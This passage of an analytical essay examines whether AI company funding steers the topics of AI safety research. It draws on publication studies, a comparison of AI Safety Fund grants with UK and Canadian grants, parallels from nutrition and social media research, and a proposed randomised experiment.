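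Suppose 40% of projects are about harms in everyday use, both among researchers who then receive company grants and among those who don't. Three years later, the share is 25% in the funded group and 35% in the other. Since the share fell by 5 percentage points without company grants, the grants account for only 10 of the 15 points lost in the funded group. Someone who studied only the funded researchers would attribute all 15 points to the grants.

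This comparison still misses part of the effect. When a company funds people who already study topics it favors, nobody changes topic, but those people publish more, which changes the mix of published work, as in the earlier example of twenty research groups. A full answer also needs counts of the whole field's publications by topic.

Most studies of AI research measure who employed a paper's authors or who paid for the work, which are easier to measure than a company's influence on what gets studied. A professor may take a Google grant and do the research they had already planned. Another professor with no company money may work on a company's benchmark because reviewers expect to see results on it. A paper by Google's own staff shows what Google chose to study and publish, but not how its grants affect other researchers.

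### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as research on safety and reliability.

The team first kept only papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", which removed about half. It then used an OpenAI model to reject most of the rest and give each remaining paper one of eight labels, such as alignment, testing, ethics and bias, or risks after release. The team split credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

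Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly on models before release. Researchers used AI models to estimate that only 15% to 35% of testing papers dealt substantively with problems after release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

The team separately searched by keyword for eight subjects it considered high-risk, such as medicine and misinformation. Papers on these subjects made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table converts the team's counts into rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

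| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies lagged behind universities mainly on medicine, misinformation and finance. They published at twice the universities' rate on false statements and coding errors, which make a product less useful to customers. This fits the idea that companies prefer to study faults their customers complain about. But universities also employ doctors and economists, who would write about medicine and finance regardless. Some of the numbers are also very small, with only six company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour.

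The search probably missed some relevant company work. It left out system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, which sometimes include tests of persuasion and misuse. The medical search would also have missed a paper about patients using chatbots if its title and abstract never mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not avoiding safety as a whole.

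The study measured company authorship, not grants, so a university paper funded by Google counted as academic. The results therefore show that companies and universities published different research, but not that company money changed what academics studied.

Companies might influence academics without paying them. The company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers, so a student looking for a thesis topic is more likely to come across the company's questions. Strauss and colleagues received money from three philanthropic funders, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also gave to the AI Safety Fund.

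### Papers and professors with company money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measures funding more directly, using the funders named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

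The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Companies may have funded people who were already prominent. The correlation between funding type and citations was also weak, at 0.133. The paper reports that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

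Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than average, by about 2 percentage points. This is poor evidence that company-funded researchers form a closed group, because the tendency was even stronger among papers with public or nonprofit funding and among papers with no funding.

The study's closest measure of topics is the range of academic fields that each group of papers cited. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. The difference is small, and the fields are so broad (computer vision and linguistics, for example) that these figures could stay the same even if researchers moved from studying discrimination to studying cyberattacks.

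The study's data end in 2022, before the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund existed. The team counted a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so repeating the study today would put grants from industry-funded nonprofits in the comparison group and make any effect of company money harder to see.

In an often quoted study from about 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish it for 149, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers. The share for all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 118 had such funding, to 73%, if all of them did.

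Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company money. Including past company jobs and company support during their own studies raises this to 32 of 33 (97%), though an internship many years earlier was enough to count. The share with company money was also 58% among all professors working on AI (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers.

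The same paper reports that 10 of 17 opinion articles (59%) on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie to a large technology company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* misreports this 59% as a share of papers in top AI journals. These figures are historical evidence that ties were common at four rich universities, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what professors studied before and after they received the money.

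### What the AI Safety Fund chose

The AI Safety Fund is a smaller but more direct test, because the Frontier Model Forum published the title of every project in the fund's second round, announced in late 2025. The table sorts those 11 projects by topic and compares them with two government programmes.

| Topic | AI Safety Fund | UK systemic safety grants | Canadian safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
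| Biological misuse | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment, oversight and AI agents | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Other technical security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy and harmful content | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Workplaces, public services and particular industries | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 20 | 10 |

Classifying projects by title required some judgement. SecureBio's project on tasks that "could enable large-scale harm" and FutureHouse's project on experimental design count as biology because of the groups' usual work. The Nemesys project counts as cybersecurity on the assumption that "ICS" means industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. Moving any of these to another row would not change the main result, which is that none of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects was mainly about everyday use, compared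 with 12 of the 20 UK projects and 6 of the 10 Canadian ones.

The AI Safety Fund chose most of the research topics before anyone applied. It issued two requests for proposals (RFPs) in November 2024 and a third in December. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity called for research such as testing whether a model could help someone obtain a dangerous virus, or removing hazardous knowledge from a model. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity called for tests of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and studies of how much they help human attackers and defenders. All three RFPs invited other ideas, but only within the same domain, so none covered a study of discrimination in hiring.

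The third call, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, also invited research on synthetic media, including whether watermarks survive attempts to remove them. No funded project's title mentions this subject. Perhaps few people applied to study it, or reviewers preferred other proposals. The fund could help show which by publishing the number of proposals it received on each topic.

In each call, the fund promises that critical views of the funders will not rule out an award. This protects a critic of OpenAI who wants to study cyberattacks, but it doesn't help a critic who thinks the fund should support research on something else. The fund also asks applicants for a record of work in AI safety, although newcomers with a promising project could apply. In Holman and Bruner's model, rewarding past work is one way early company money can keep influencing a field.

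The Meridian Institute was still running the fund when these calls went out, and the winners were chosen independently. But the choice of subjects was not independent, since the Frontier Model Forum describes the fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum.

### Public funders also choose topics

The UK and Canadian programmes look broader partly because their organisers asked for different things. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the British programme offered grants of up to £200,000 and received more than 300 applications. Two public research bodies led the assessment, with over 150 outside reviewers, and the institute made the final choice. The winning projects include work on AI in court decisions, AI risk training for union workers and wearable devices that threaten privacy.

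The British call was also limited in scope. The UK AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines the subject as risks to society from the use of AI, beyond what individual models can do, so a proposal to test one model's knowledge of viruses would have been a poor fit. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* adds a preference for concrete solutions to significant risks.

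The national government gave each of Canada's ten projects $100,000 for a year, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. The projects range from foreign interference in politics to safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the wider research programme chose to start with known and emerging risks, leave aside the possibility that a superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival, and exclude AI's environmental effects.

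The comparison therefore shows that any funder's choice of subjects has a large effect on what it funds, but not that the AI Safety Fund's subjects came from its company donors. Some of the fund's philanthropic donors may have wanted research on weapons and cyberattacks just as much.

The two kinds of funding also support some similar research. One of the Canadian grants supports Gillian Hadfield's work on how groups of AI agents reason about shared rules, and the AI Safety Fund gave the University of Toronto money to study how punishment might regulate groups of AI agents. Researchers can seek either kind of funding, at least for questions like these.

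### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

Medicine has a longer record of company sponsorship. Researchers at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors affect the research agenda in various fields, mostly health-related. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour research on products or activities they could sell (University of Sydney, 2018).

*Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* describes the other 17 studies in its summary of the same review. Seven used companies' internal documents and found deliberate efforts to reshape whole areas of research. Ten used questionnaires or interviews with researchers, most of whom knew that sponsorship could influence their goals.

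Internal documents are especially useful because they can show what a company wanted. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes sugar industry records from 1959 to 1971. The industry funded research on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which diverted attention from efforts to get people to eat less sugar. A working vaccine would still have been a real benefit. *The Science for Profit Model* describes a similar strategy, in which companies fund studies that may use sound methods but whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome for the company.

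Counting topics gives weaker evidence. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in one study of projects sponsored by food companies, 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Without similar figures for independent projects, a reader can't tell how much of this gap is due to the sponsors. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues used a better design in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*. They classified randomised trials of nutrition treatments for obesity by topic and funder, then looked for an association between the two.

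Funding can affect a study's results as well as its topic, and evidence of the effect on results is easier to find. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes this effect on results as well established across many fields, even after accounting for the quality of studies' methods. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* examined ten leading nutrition journals from 2018 and found that results favoured the food industry in 55.6% of articles with industry involvement, compared with 9.7% of a random sample of articles without it.

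The two kinds of effect can be hard to separate. A dairy company that funds only studies of calcium and bones will probably get favourable results without anyone manipulating the data. In the nutrition study, articles with and without industry involvement had similar shares of unfavourable findings, so those without it mostly had findings that neither helped nor hurt the industry. Companies could produce roughly this pattern by funding questions likely to have a welcome answer, but biased methods or unpublished results could also produce it.

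*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies that disagree about whether company money has shifted research agendas, and criticises the methods of both sides. Interviews are unreliable because researchers may not notice what influences them. Studies of direct sponsorship are weak because company interests may also affect researchers who take no company money. If whole fields follow the sponsors, comparing sponsored and unsponsored researchers will show little difference.

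### Topics in social media research

Social media research is a closer match for AI, since some of the same companies are involved and outsiders often depend on them for data. In a 2026 study of 295 articles, Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked at topics as well as undisclosed ties. Grouping articles that cited similar earlier work produced five clusters: the sharing of misinformation, how platforms work, mental health, social networks and political behaviour.

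If industry ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the articles in each cluster should have had them. Three clusters roughly fitted this pattern. Ties were unusually common in the misinformation cluster, where many articles described experiments on why people share false headlines. They were unusually rare in the cluster on how platforms work, where evidence of harmful design would be most likely to appear.

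The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many articles as the platform cluster but about half as many citations per article. Industry support may have produced more research on users' behaviour than other scientists found useful. But the difference in topic could also explain the difference in industry ties, rather than the reverse. An experiment on false headlines may be cheap and easy to run with a company's help, while a study of how posts spread can sometimes use public data and needs no partner.

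The support was also concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted "company-years", one for each year an author had funding from, or worked with, a given company. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total, and one author had 33. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had industry ties. Such people also review other researchers' work, and 30% of the 82 reviewers named in the articles had recent industry ties.

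This pattern is consistent with companies favouring a few researchers, but also with companies seeking out people who were already successful. The study doesn't establish whether ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers whose priorities they liked. The team withheld the data to protect the identities of the people in it, so outsiders can't easily use it to test these explanations. The team disclosed several small ties of its own, including company-paid accommodation at two conferences and Microsoft support for a centre where two of the four authors work.

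### What carries over to AI safety

At least one lesson from these fields applies to AI safety with little change. Many company ties go undeclared, so a study that relies on acknowledgements will count some company-funded researchers as having no company funding.

The sugar and social media cases suggest looking for research that places the blame outside the company. Seven of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects concern biology or cyberattacks, where the danger usually involves a malicious user. Strauss and colleagues say companies' own reports also concentrate on malicious use and neglect harm from ordinary commercial use, such as the use of a product designed to be addictive.

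The comparison with sugar research is imperfect. Research on biological misuse can lead directly to limits on a company's product, whereas a vaccine against tooth decay would have let people go on eating sugar. A model that helps build a weapon also contributes to the danger. A closer AI equivalent of the sugar research would be a programme that studied how to train users to spot false answers but not why the model gave them.

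Medicine also has better evidence than AI safety. It has companies' internal documents, and its trials usually follow a standard format, so their topics and funders are fairly easy to count. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) point out that technology companies have large internal research teams that are not obliged to share their work, and budgets far larger than any academic laboratory's. A count of published papers could therefore miss a good deal of what companies know about their products.

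The size of the effect is even less likely to carry over to AI safety. Food and drug companies usually fund research on a particular product, whereas known company grants for AI safety are often pooled with other money and are small compared with philanthropic funding. But AI companies also control access to many of the models that researchers need.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Many researchers study alignment and weapons risks because they believe advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people, and they would want to study these risks whoever paid. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' neglect of problems that arise when AI is in use to both "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns", and their data cannot separate the two.

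A funder that shares the belief but is not an AI company provides one test. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research emphasised the risk that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the field's largest funder, so a focus on extreme risks does not require a grant from an AI company. The test is imperfect because philanthropy has growing ties to AI wealth. But people worried about these risks well before the companies had much money to give away, and Strauss and colleagues trace the focus on alignment to writers such as Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence came out in 2014.

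A survey can also test the role of beliefs. *Studying People to Study AI*, a study from the University of Toronto and McGill University, surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, most of them contacted through a 2026 conference. Respondents rated the seriousness of four possible harms, including human extinction and the loss of human skills. Technical researchers and those who study AI's social effects gave similar ratings, but the technical researchers saw less value in studies with human participants.

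Among the survey's respondents, training seems to explain preferences about methods better than disagreement about risk does. This matters for the research agenda because some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are very hard to study without human participants. But the respondents had chosen to work in a field that mixes safety and ethics, and may agree with one another more than most AI researchers do. The survey also did not compare people with and without company funding.

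Cost is a third explanation. Respondents rated obstacles to studies with people on a scale from 0 to 4, giving lack of time an average of 2.6 and lack of money 2.3. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. This difference in cost will lead researchers to produce a lot of benchmarks even if no company expresses a preference for them.

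The AI Safety Fund's grants complicate this explanation. Its biology and cybersecurity calls offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, enough to pay for the abandoned study. At least two of the winning titles describe experiments with people, and both appear to concern cybersecurity. So the money helped researchers afford a more expensive method, but for subjects the fund had already chosen.

Supervisors can influence students' research as much as funders do. One student told the team that their adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and building more powerful AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Another said that a supervisor opposed research with human subjects. Neither student said a company had objected, though companies may have influenced what the supervisors considered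 good research.

Researchers may avoid studying problems that arise in everyday use of AI because they can't get companies' usage records. Refusing company grants would not solve this, but requiring companies to share the records with approved researchers might help. Strauss and colleagues recommend a system with different levels of access for academics, auditors and regulators.

Company money can also add research on everyday harms. OpenAI's 2026 programmes on children and teenagers fund such research, so companies do not avoid all questions of this kind. A fairer hypothesis is that they fund questions whose answers they expect to find tolerable. Testing it would require examining the proposals they rejected.

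### A study that could settle the matter

An experiment could separate the effect of who funds the research from the effect of restricting its topics. Before any call for proposals, several hundred safety researchers would privately register the projects they hoped to do next. The organisers would then offer each researcher the same amount of money on one of four randomly assigned sets of terms. Half would get company money and half public money. Within each half, some could study anything in AI safety and others would have to choose from a list of topics.

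The table shows invented results, as the share of projects that deal with everyday harms.

| Donor | Topics from a list | Free choice of topic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10% | 20% |
| Government | 10% | 40% |

In this hypothetical example, the donor makes no difference when researchers must choose from a list of topics, because the list already limits what they can propose. When they can choose freely, researchers who know that companies are paying propose half as many projects on everyday harms as those who don't. If a real study found this, it would be good evidence that researchers adjust their plans to suit a company even when it asks for nothing.

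By a standard calculation, the organisers would need about 80 researchers in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, and about 350 per group to detect a fall from 40% to 30%. A $100,000 grant for each researcher in four groups of 80 would cost $32 million. That is a lot for one study, but it is only about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, and the money would also pay for 320 research projects.

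The registered plans would show who had changed direction. People who did not know which donor was funding each researcher would classify the topics, and the organisers would publish the analysis plan in advance. The organisers would have to follow the researchers for several years, since projects on new subjects take time to publish. All participants would have to be willing to accept company money, so the results would not apply to researchers who refuse it on principle. Both donors would have to be real, because falsely telling researchers that a company was paying would be deceptive.

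This experiment would not measure selection, because it assigns money at random, whereas companies choose what to fund. A second, much cheaper study could measure it by having two panels score the same proposals, one including company staff and the other with no company ties. If the company panel consistently gave lower scores than the other panel to proposals on everyday harms, or to methods that tend to find more harm, that would be direct evidence of selection. A third panel could rate each proposal's scientific quality, to check whether the company panel had simply marked down weaker work.

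The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project already have the proposals needed for this second study. Applicants would have to give permission, and some biological proposals might be too sensitive to share, but new reviewers could assess the others without seeing the applicants' names or the original decisions. The study would still miss researchers who read the calls and decided not to apply. To find them, the organisers would have to survey researchers in the field and ask what they would have proposed if the topics had been open.
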